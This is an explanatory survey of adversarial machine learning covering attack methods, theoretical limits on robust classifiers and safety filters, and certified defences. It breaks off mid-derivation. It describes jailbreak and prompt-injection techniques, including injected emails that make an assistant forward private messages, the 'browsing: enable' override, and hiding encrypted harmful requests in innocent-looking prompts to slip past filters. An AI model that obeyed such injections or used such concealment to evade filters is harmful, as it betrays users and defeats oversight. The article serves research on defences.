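# Why no adversarial defence has been perfect, and why defences need so much manual tuning

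## What a defence promises, and where people have to tune it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of ways to withstand them. It centres on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, researchers showed how to evade spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct adversarial examples for neural networks. Attackers have since fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers and face recognition with printed spectacle frames. An adversarial defence is any change to a model, its training or its surroundings intended to make such inputs fail.

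In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe even the simplest version of the problem, defending against tiny changes to an image's pixels, as largely unsolved after a decade of work. The NIST taxonomy calls the design of defences "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". To see how these two problems are related, it helps to start with what a defence claims.

### The threat model

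A defence is meant to stop only the attacks covered by its threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they know and what they may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without it no experiment could prove the defence wrong.

An attacker may accept any wrong answer or may want a particular one. For example, someone who writes a malicious program wants the detector to classify it as harmless, and usually has no interest in making the detector flag harmless programs.

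For images, the main restriction on the attacker is usually the size of the change. Researchers choose a way to measure the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′, then set a limit on it, called the perturbation budget and written ε. The altered input counts as an adversarial example if the distance is at most ε and the model gets x′ wrong. The most common distance (the ℓ∞ norm) is the largest change to any single pixel, and a common budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Researchers assume that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows, so it should not alter the model's answer either.

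A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's internal parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see what the model returns, which may include its numerical scores or just its final answer. Black-box access protects a model less than one might expect, because an attacker can build a substitute model and practise on it, and an input that fools one model often fools another. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers for each input, provided it is easy to replace and impossible to extract. A fixed random vector added to every output doesn't qualify, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

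Researchers then use two numbers to measure how well a defence did. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Attack success rate is the share of attempts or targets on which the attacker achieves the goal set out in the threat model. Both depend heavily on the attacker. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested their best network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. It kept 64% accuracy against black-box attackers and 46% against white-box ones. Any published figure for robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a better attack can only lower it.

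### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only multiplication to explain why changes too small to see can matter.

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. Suppose one has 1,000 inputs, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and its score on one example is +0.3. An attacker who may change each input by at most 0.05 lowers every input that has a positive weight by that amount and raises every input that has a negative one by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, but all 1,000 together lower it by 0.5, from +0.3 to −0.2, which changes the answer to "no".

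In general, the attack moves the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The budget limits each change but not their sum. With 100 inputs instead of 1,000, the same attack would have moved the score by only 0.05, which is too little to change the classification.

The damage comes from the direction of the changes. If the attacker chose each sign by tossing a coin, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.016, roughly a nineteenth of what is needed. This is why a model can withstand random noise and still fail against a much smaller change whose direction an attacker has chosen. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the effect in a linear model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of ordinary images and on 99% of images altered by at most 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0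 to 1.

Neural networks are nonlinear, but their designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore predicted that the same attack would work on neural networks. They found that a change of 0.007 per pixel was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, labelled a photograph. This shows that a model can be vulnerable without having any unusual flaw, though linearity is probably not the full explanation. Rando and colleagues say the field still does not fully understand why these weaknesses exist.

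### Searching for the worst change

In a linear classifier the worst change can be read straight off the weights. In a neural network the best direction shifts as the input moves, so the attacker has to search. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the loss, a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong, and on the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction that raises the loss fastest. Against a budget on the change to each pixel, it runs as follows:

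1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any pixel has strayed further than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, for anything from a few dozen to a thousand or more rounds, then start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

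Suppose a pixel starts at brightness 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. It can reach 108 in four rounds. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the fourth instruction returns it to 108. Meanwhile, the other pixels keep changing, which may alter the gradient and make this pixel darker again.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst case. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but allowed that isolated worse points might exist. So when PGD fails against a model, that is evidence of robustness, but its strength depends on whether the gradients were useful to the attack.

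### The same problem in text

Language models have brought two further kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to produce something its developer forbids. A prompt injection is an instruction, hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the model act against its own user. For example, an injected email might get an assistant to forward private messages to the attacker. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, regard both as instances of a problem the field had already studied for a decade, which is how to make a model behave as intended even when an attacker chooses its input.

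The same structure applies to chatbots, but most of the measurements do not carry over. For an image, it makes sense to measure a change by its distance from the original, because the right answer depends on the original (turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack). A chatbot should withhold instructions for a bomb whatever the prompt is, so there is no original to measure from and the attacker may write anything. The NIST taxonomy describes an attack that draws a forbidden word as a picture in keyboard characters, and a chatbot that refuses the plain word gives the harmful answer.

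A word also can't be changed by 0.05, so attackers search in other ways. One method that Nasr and colleagues used has a language model suggest prompts, scores each by how the target responds, and uses the scores to update the model that suggested them. People also search for prompts by hand, often with better results.

Success is also harder to measure for language models. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers commonly ask another language model to judge the output. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. They also note that a defence built on a filter resembling the judge can score almost perfectly without being much good. The measured attack success rate therefore includes the judge's errors, a problem that misclassification rates for images don't have.

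Rando and colleagues are unconvinced that jailbreaks are easier to defend against than attacks on image classifiers, because an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and assemble the answers. The argument that jailbreaks are easier is that a chatbot only has to always avoid certain outputs, whereas a classifier has to give the right answer in each case.

### Moving second, and what "perfect" would mean

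Mądry and colleagues wrote the whole contest as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, L for the loss, and S for the set of changes δ that the threat model allows. The defender first picks one θ for all inputs. The attacker then picks the worst δ against that θ for each input separately.

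A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. With a budget of 8/255, each number can take up to 17 values, which allows about 10^3,780 versions of a single image. The defence has to classify all of them correctly, because the attacker needs only one error. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it means that no attack works, which a list of failed attacks can't establish. Random testing barely helps, since a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs.

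An attacker who moves second can also study the defence before choosing a method. An attack designed this way is called adaptive, while a static evaluation runs a fixed set of attacks chosen without knowledge of the defence. A defence can look much stronger under static evaluation than it does against adaptive attacks, because some defences only make gradients useless to the attacker (gradient masking) and don't remove the adversarial examples. Only a certificate removes the attacker's advantage of moving second. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated size alters the model's answer on a given input, and it covers only that input.

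A perfect defence withstands every attack its threat model allows without unacceptably impairing ordinary use. The second condition is needed because a chatbot that refuses every request is safe from jailbreaks but useless. An attack outside the threat model does not refute the defence. If the defender promised to withstand changes up to a certain size under one distance measure, an adversarial example that is small only under another measure may show that the promise was of little practical use, but it does not show that the promise was broken.

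A defence can count as perfect in this sense if breaking it would take more computation than anyone can muster, which is the standard cryptographers use. Nasr and colleagues accept that standard, and add that a defence does not come close to it if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. Carlini, in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, borrows a loose comparison from the computer scientist David Evans to show how far apart cryptography and machine learning are. Cryptographers aim to hold an attacker's chance of success to 2^−128, and call a scheme broken if it reaches 2^−127. In machine learning, the aim is one half, and a defence is called broken if the chance reaches one.

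### Four places where people do the tuning

Hand-tuning means that people choose a defence's design, settings, thresholds or repairs, usually by trial and error. It happens at four points, which differ in how far they could be automated.

People have to choose the threat model, including ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change each pixel, because no dataset contains the correct value. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no reason to react to changes smaller than the precision of the camera, which is 1/255 for ordinary digital images. For handwritten digits, however, they used a budget of 0.25, because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits easily. That argument is sensible, but it depends on a human judgement about what people can see. The choice of threat model also affects how much a result is worth. Carlini and colleagues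 think that a model which fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, but that withstanding small changes doesn't guarantee it will withstand those attackers.

People also set hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training rather than learned from data. Goodfellow and colleagues were early users of adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks generated against it as it learns, and they had to decide how much weight to give the attacked images relative to the clean ones. They weighted the two equally and reported that this first guess "worked well enough that we did not feel the need to explore more". They did enlarge the network, from 240 units per layer to 1,600, and changed the rule for when to stop training. Settings with no obvious connection to security can also affect robustness. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) reports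 that lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, improved robustness by up to 64% against attacks transferred from another model. Defending against attacks that repeatedly query the target called for different settings, and the researchers used a search algorithm to find a compromise. In this case, a machine can do some of the tuning once a person has chosen which attacks to defend against.

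Many defences compute a suspicion score and reject any input that scores above a threshold, which somebody has to set. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also turns away more ordinary users. If a service handles a million harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 10,000 refusals a day. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to publish the whole curve of this trade-off instead of one flattering point, but somebody still has to choose where on the curve to operate. According to Vassilev and colleagues, in most cases there is no mathematically best trade-off, and organisations have to decide what to give up.

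The last kind of tuning is repair, in which someone works out why an attack got through and changes the defence. Nasr and colleagues recall an early example, in which developers added the line "browsing: disable" to a model's instructions and attackers soon learned to write "browsing: enable". Developers responded with longer and more careful instructions. The NIST taxonomy lists it as normal practice to watch the system in use and fix the weakness after a successful attack. Unlike the other three kinds of tuning, repair has no natural end, because attackers can respond to each fix.

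### Tuning the attack is a separate matter

Attacks have settings too. PGD needs a step size, a number of rounds, a number of restarts and a loss to maximise, and values that work against one defence may fail against the next. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) wrote in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated and always need tuning to the defence at hand. That claim is about testing, and it does not show that the defence itself needs hand-tuning. The two are easy to confuse because the same researchers often tune both the attack and the defence in the same paper.

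A competent test will show the weakness of a defence that could have been tuned better. Bad tuning of the attack is harder to notice, because it makes the defence look stronger than it is and the resulting number looks just like a good one. Carlini and colleagues suggest some checks. Doubling the number of rounds should not raise the attack's success rate; if it does, the search had not finished. A bigger budget should always help the attacker, and with a big enough one the model should do no better than guessing. They also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, since the defence has in effect been fitted to it.

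These checks take more work for language models. GCG, a widely used automatic attack, makes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Nasr and colleagues noted in 2025 that skilled people routinely outperform such methods through creative trial and error, so anyone testing a text defence has to worry most about hand-made attacks.

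## Mathematical limits on robust classifiers and filters

A long run of broken defences could mean that nobody has found the right method yet, or that there is no right method to find. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible explanations for why every known classifier is vulnerable:

- No robust classifier exists.
- A robust classifier exists, but learning it takes too much training data.
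- The data would be enough, but finding the classifier takes too much computation.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

A perfect defence is impossible only if no robust classifier exists. If one does exist, a shortage of data or computation would make it difficult to build, perhaps too difficult ever to achieve in practice. Theorists have proved that each of these three obstacles occurs in some classification task. It is much harder to tell whether any of them occurs with photographs or chatbot prompts, because every proof depends on assumptions about the data or the model.

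### Errors lie close to everything in high dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, introduced a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, so a classifier only needs to work out how far a point is from that centre.

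A neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on another 20 million. PGD, restricted to moving along the sphere, still found errors. On average, the nearest error was 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

This happens because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator. On a globe, a cap around the North Pole that covers 1% of the surface extends down to about 79 degrees north. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface extends to within about 6 degrees of the equator, so most points are a short distance from the cap. Errors that cover the same area in any other arrangement are even closer to the remaining points.

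Gilmer and colleagues turned this into a bound that holds for any model. If it has accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off the lower share p of a bell curve. For 99% accuracy and n = 500, this gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. To double the distance, the error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Three quite different networks all came close to the bound.

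On the spheres, then, a classifier that makes even a few errors cannot be robust to much larger changes. This limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. A network built from squared terms, which suits spheres, learned a correct boundary from unlimited data and had no adversarial examples. When trained on a million examples instead, the same network also classified 20 million random test points correctly, but most of its 500 coefficients were wrong and it had adversarial examples.

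The effect occurs for strings of bits as well as spheres. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes an earlier result in which an attacker who changes on the order of √n bits in an n-bit string can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%. For a 10,000-bit string, that is on the order of 100 changes.

These results start from a classifier's ordinary errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes them from bounds that apply even to a classifier with no ordinary errors, where the geometry of the problem alone creates adversarial examples. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that needs no ordinary errors but does need the images in a class to be spread out. Take images made of n numbers between 0 and 1, and let U be the highest density that a class reaches, where 1 means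 an even spread over all possible images. If the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of all possible images, then a random member of the class is either already misclassified or within distance ε of another label, with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

If U = 1, a change with a Euclidean (straight-line) length of 1 is enough to cause misclassification for 99.97% of images, so a perfect defence against such changes is impossible. This is a tiny change, since the space of CIFAR-10 images measures about 55 from corner to corner.

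However, a class spread evenly over the whole space would consist mostly of random static. Suppose each number in a CIFAR-10 image were limited to half of its range. U would then be 2^3,072, and the formula would give no guarantee for changes shorter than about 18, which typically means changing every number in the image by a third of the full brightness range. A budget of 8/255 per number allows a length of at most 1.7. Neighbouring pixels in real images also resemble each other, which concentrates the classes further, so the theorem gives little reason to think that defending against the usual budgets is hopeless.

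Shafahi and colleagues also tested the common belief that classifiers are more vulnerable when images have more pixels. They enlarged MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Ordinarily trained classifiers became easier to fool, but they proved that the fundamental limit on robustness stayed the same when the attacker's budget was scaled up with the image. They attributed more of the vulnerability to the complexity of the images, because CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable than classifiers for enlarged digits with almost the same number of pixel values. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance measure, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

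Some evidence suggests that digit classifiers could be more robust. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST and lay an average distance of 6.59 from the images. A real network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, seems right to call the sphere bound "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

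### When robustness costs accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) describes a task in which the most accurate classifier is necessarily fragile. The task has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also has many weak features, which are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η for class +1 and −η for class −1.

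With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the average. If an attacker can change each feature by 2η, or 0.06, moving every weak feature towards the wrong class turns an average of about +0.03 into about −0.03. The weak features then look exactly as they would if the input belonged to the other class. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse it.

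This limits every classifier. Suppose the strong feature is right for 9,500 of 10,000 inputs and wrong for 500. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy makes only 100 errors. In the 500 cases where the strong feature conflicts with the weak ones, it can therefore follow the strong feature at most 100 times, or 20% of the time. The attack turns the other 9,500 inputs into conflicts that look the same as these 500, so the classifier follows the strong feature in at most 20% of them and gets at most 1,900 right. In the original 500 cases, all the features now point to the wrong class. Robust accuracy is at most 1,900 out of 10,000, or 19%.

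For the general bound, let p be the probability that the strong feature is right. Let A be the classifier's error rate when the strong and weak features agree, and B the rate at which it follows the strong feature when they conflict. The ordinary error rate is pA + (1 − p)B, which may be at most δ. Under attack, accuracy is (1 − p)A + pB. Since p is at least one half, the best use of the permitted errors is to set A to 0 and B to δ/(1 − p), which gives

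$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the limit on robust accuracy is 19 times the ordinary error rate. A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. So robustness is possible in this task, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by about four points. More data would not reduce this loss, because it comes from the task itself.

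Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern on real images. Training a CIFAR-10 network against changes of up to 8/255 raised its robust accuracy from 0% to 41.9% and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. The theorem may explain this trade-off, but only if CIFAR-10 resembles the artificial task.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that image classifiers do not inherently have to trade accuracy for robustness. The researchers measured the distance between images of different classes in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and a simplified version of ImageNet. Distance in the table is the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

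| Dataset | Distance between the closest training images of different classes | Usual attack budget | Distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

Test images lie slightly further still from the training images of other classes.

In every case the gap is at least three times the budget, after the researchers set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures. They then proved that if classes are separated, a classifier that is both accurate and robust always exists. It gives each input the label of the class with the closest member. If classes are at least 2r apart, a change smaller than r leaves an image closer to its own class than to any other. For CIFAR-10 the measured gap would allow changes of up to 0.106, more than three times the usual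 budget.

The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues lacks this separation, because its classes overlap and its attacker can move each weak feature all the way from one class's mean to the other's. The argument that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict therefore looks weak for these four datasets. Yang and colleagues showed that a robust classifier probably exists for them, and they blame current training methods for the failure to find it. But building the classifier in their proof requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, including the ones nobody has photographed.

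### Learning robustly takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form round, bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions. They chose the width of the clouds so that a single training example is enough to classify new points with 99% accuracy. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, a robust classifier needs about ε²√d examples, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. With substantially fewer, any learning algorithm has a robust error rate of almost one half, whatever kind of model it trains.

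The simplest classifier for this task uses the training example as its weights, which are mostly noise. On an ordinary new point, the noise cancels out. But an attacker can use the noisy weights to choose which way to push each input so that the effects add up, as in the linear example of the previous section. Robustness therefore takes more examples, because averaging them shrinks the noise until the attacker has too little to exploit.

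The factor √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, ignoring the unknown constants. Robustness therefore takes much more training data, but this doesn't make it impossible. Something similar happens in real networks. Schmidt and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 that classified all its training images correctly even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. It classified 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so it was mostly the robustness that failed to generalise. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses how much the amount of training data matters.

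Robustness does not always require extra data. In a second task, every feature is either +1 or −1, like the pixels of a handwritten digit, which are mostly black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But if the classifier first rounds every feature back to +1 or −1, any small change disappears and one example is again enough. Adding a similar rounding step to an MNIST network also greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to become robust.

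Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn doubt that data are the main obstacle. They proved that if a robust classifier exists among N candidates, the number of examples needed to identify it grows only with the logarithm of N. Schmidt and colleagues' task, which uses bell-shaped data distributions, involves about 2^d candidates, so on the order of d examples are always enough. But the method in the proof involves trying every candidate, which could take longer than the age of the universe.

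### A robust classifier can be too hard to find

The same three researchers constructed a task in which a robust rule is hard to search for, even though a modest number of examples contains enough information to find it. They started with a bell-shaped cloud of points in many dimensions, chose a few directions at random and hid two well-separated classes along them. From other directions, the classes look almost the same. A simple linear rule can also tell the classes apart, and an efficient algorithm can learn it, but it is fragile.

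They proved that no efficient "statistical query" algorithm can find the robust rule. These algorithms learn only by asking for averages over the data, such as the average gradient, and most standard methods work this way. Even if the averages are extremely precise, the number an algorithm must ask for grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The proof doesn't cover methods that compare individual examples, such as looking up the nearest neighbour, although the researchers believe the task is hard in general. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), Bubeck, Lee and colleagues later constructed a task that is hard for any efficient algorithm, provided a standard cryptographic assumption holds. A robust classifier exists for this task, and it withstands changes about as large as the examples themselves.

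These tasks are deliberately unnatural, and human vision suggests that real images are easier. People still recognise a cat in a photograph that has been altered to fool a network, so a robust classifier for natural images appears to exist, and a brain can run it. Bubeck and colleagues use this as evidence against the view that no robust classifier exists, although they note that people make some mistakes too. It is weaker evidence that one is easy to find, since human vision evolved over a very long time. Tsipras and colleagues add that people score worse than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a machine as robust as a person might also have a person's error rate.

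### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard

A defender might settle for less and only try to notice altered inputs and reject them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this is not much of a concession. Suppose a detector accepts ordinary images and labels them correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version altered by up to 8/255. Anyone who has it can build a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes of up to 4/255:

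1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts, use its label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within 4/255 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within 4/255 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original, and the detector never accepts an image with a wrong label within that distance. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

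The construction also works in reverse. A classifier that withstands perturbations of up to 4/255 can be turned into a detector for 8/255 by rejecting any input within 4/255 of an image that the classifier labels differently. Both constructions need too large a search to be practical, but they are useful for checking claims. One detector's reported results implied 75% robust accuracy for a classifier at a perturbation budget where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr found that the results reported for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a breakthrough of this kind. None of the detectors' papers had mentioned it, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

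The theorem doesn't rule out a perfect detector, and the detectors' claims could be true if a slow classifier might, in principle, achieve what fast ones cannot. Tramèr thinks this unlikely because data seem to limit current classifiers more than computation does. Many of the difficulties of classification also apply to detection, including the accuracy trade-off and the need for extra data, with the distance adjusted by a factor of two. The results on computation don't apply, because they concern efficient algorithms and the search is inefficient. The proof also requires a proper measure of distance, so it doesn't cover attacks such as stickers, whose size is measured by the area they cover.

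### Filters weaker than the model they guard

For language models, the closest thing to a detector is a filter that reads prompts or answers and blocks the harmful ones. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that such filters cannot protect some language models. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not.

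Their puzzle is to square a number t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. If n is 77 and the starting number is 2, ten squarings give the remainders 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of this work by using a theorem about remainders to reduce the exponent 2^10 to 4, and 2^4 is 16. With an n of hundreds of digits and a huge t, the person who made the puzzle can still get the answer quickly. Cryptographers believe that everybody else has to do the squarings one after another, even with many computers.

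The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer and hides the result in an innocent-looking prompt. For example, a program might write harmless prompts by choosing randomly between words such as "big" and "large". The attacker replaces the random choices with the encrypted bits. Since these bits look random, the prompt looks like any other the program might write. The model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle to decrypt the request, and carries it out.

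No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from harmless ones, if such puzzles exist and the filter has to let many harmless prompts through. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model has a public encryption key, even a filter with considerably more computing time fails. Ball and colleagues proved a related result for filters that may rewrite a prompt without changing its meaning.

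They also proved that filtering the answers can fail, even if the filter has more time than the model. This matters only when harm is difficult to recognise. Otherwise, as the researchers point out, an output filter is trivial to build.

Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make an AI system safe. Their proofs support this as a claim about guarantees for every possible model, but they do not show that filters fail on the models people use. The model in the proof contains machinery for decoding hidden requests, and the researchers themselves call its behaviour contrived. But they point out that contrived weaknesses have been exploited in practice before. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. This precedent is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone, especially with an untrusted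 model.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives a newer impossibility theorem for wrappers that rewrite prompts before a model reads them. It assumes that the wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged, small changes to a prompt cause only small changes to the rewritten version, and the space of prompts has no gaps between safe and unsafe regions. Under these conditions, the wrapper must leave some prompt exactly on the safety threshold unchanged. Safe prompts lie arbitrarily close to that prompt and pass through unchanged, so changing it would violate the second assumption.

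That conclusion alone is weak. Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes how dangerous a prompt is, with a threshold of 0.5. A wrapper that left everything below 0.5 unchanged and turned 0.6 into 0.4 and 0.7 into 0.3 could meet all three conditions and fail only at exactly 0.5. To prove that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, the paper must also assume that danger rises near the threshold faster than the wrapper can reduce it.

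Real prompts are also made of separate words, so they do not vary smoothly. The paper answers that a smooth function can always be fitted to any finite set of observations, but the problematic point on the threshold might then not correspond to any actual text. More importantly, the theorem does not cover systems that can refuse a prompt, as AI companies' safeguard classifiers do.

### What the proofs imply about hand-tuning

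None of these theorems is about hand-tuning, and none shows that a good defence needs it. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, ordinary training produces a fragile classifier, but they proved that adversarial training finds the robust one without manual repairs afterwards. A bound that covers every possible classifier applies whether a person or a program chose the settings. If the task of Schmidt and colleagues describes the real situation, for example, no amount of tuning will make up for missing data.

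Somebody still has to choose the budget ε, which in that task determines which features the classifier can safely use, and decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness. Suppose one classifier has 99% ordinary accuracy and 19% robust accuracy, and another has 95% on both. The second gives more correct answers if attackers alter more than 5% of the inputs. Nobody can learn that share from the training data, because it depends on who will attack and may change once attackers learn which classifier is in use.

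Human knowledge can sometimes replace data or computation. The rounding step for handwritten digits works because somebody noticed that the pixels are nearly all black or white. A person who knew the hidden directions in the task of Bubeck and colleagues could write down the robust classifier. But someone who adjusts the settings of a standard training method by trial and error, guided only by its measured accuracy, faces the same exponential bound as a program that does so.

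Ball and colleagues proved that their disguised prompts defeat every sufficiently fast filter, including one patched after each earlier attack. For a model built like theirs, patching alone would never stop these attacks, and the defender would have to give the filter more computing time or look inside the model.

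## Defences that come with a proof

A certificate ends the cycle of attack and repair for the inputs and changes it covers, unless the proof or the program that implements it contains a mistake.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which it has a certificate at a stated radius, the largest change that the proof covers. It is a lower limit on the model's robust accuracy at that radius, whereas accuracy measured with attacks is an upper limit.

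Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that a certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a model confidently labels a cat as a dog, the certificate only guarantees that it will make the same mistake on all sufficiently similar pictures. Certificates are also subject to the geometric limits described in the previous section, so where errors lie close to most inputs, the certified radii have to be small.

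### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get certificates from any image classifier, however large. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for the same technique, which works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
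2. Run the original classifier on every copy.
3. Return the most common answer.
4. Use the shares of the vote to calculate a radius within which that answer cannot change.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the noise added to a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has a typical length of 194, while the attacker's change has a length of about 1.

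To derive the radius, suppose that class A wins a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up, class B, wins a share p_B. An attacker adds a change δ to the image, which shifts every noisy copy by δ. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the classifier beyond these two shares, so they work out the most votes A could lose under any classifier that produces them.

Only a copy's position along the direction of δ matters, because the shift leaves the cloud unchanged in all other directions. The shift makes copies far behind the original image rarer and copies far ahead of it more common. The worst classifier therefore labels every copy behind one boundary A, where A loses the most votes, and every copy beyond another boundary B, where B gains the most.

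For A to win a share p_A before the attack, its boundary must be Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations ahead of the original image. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards that boundary by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. After the attack, A's share is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

and B's share is at most

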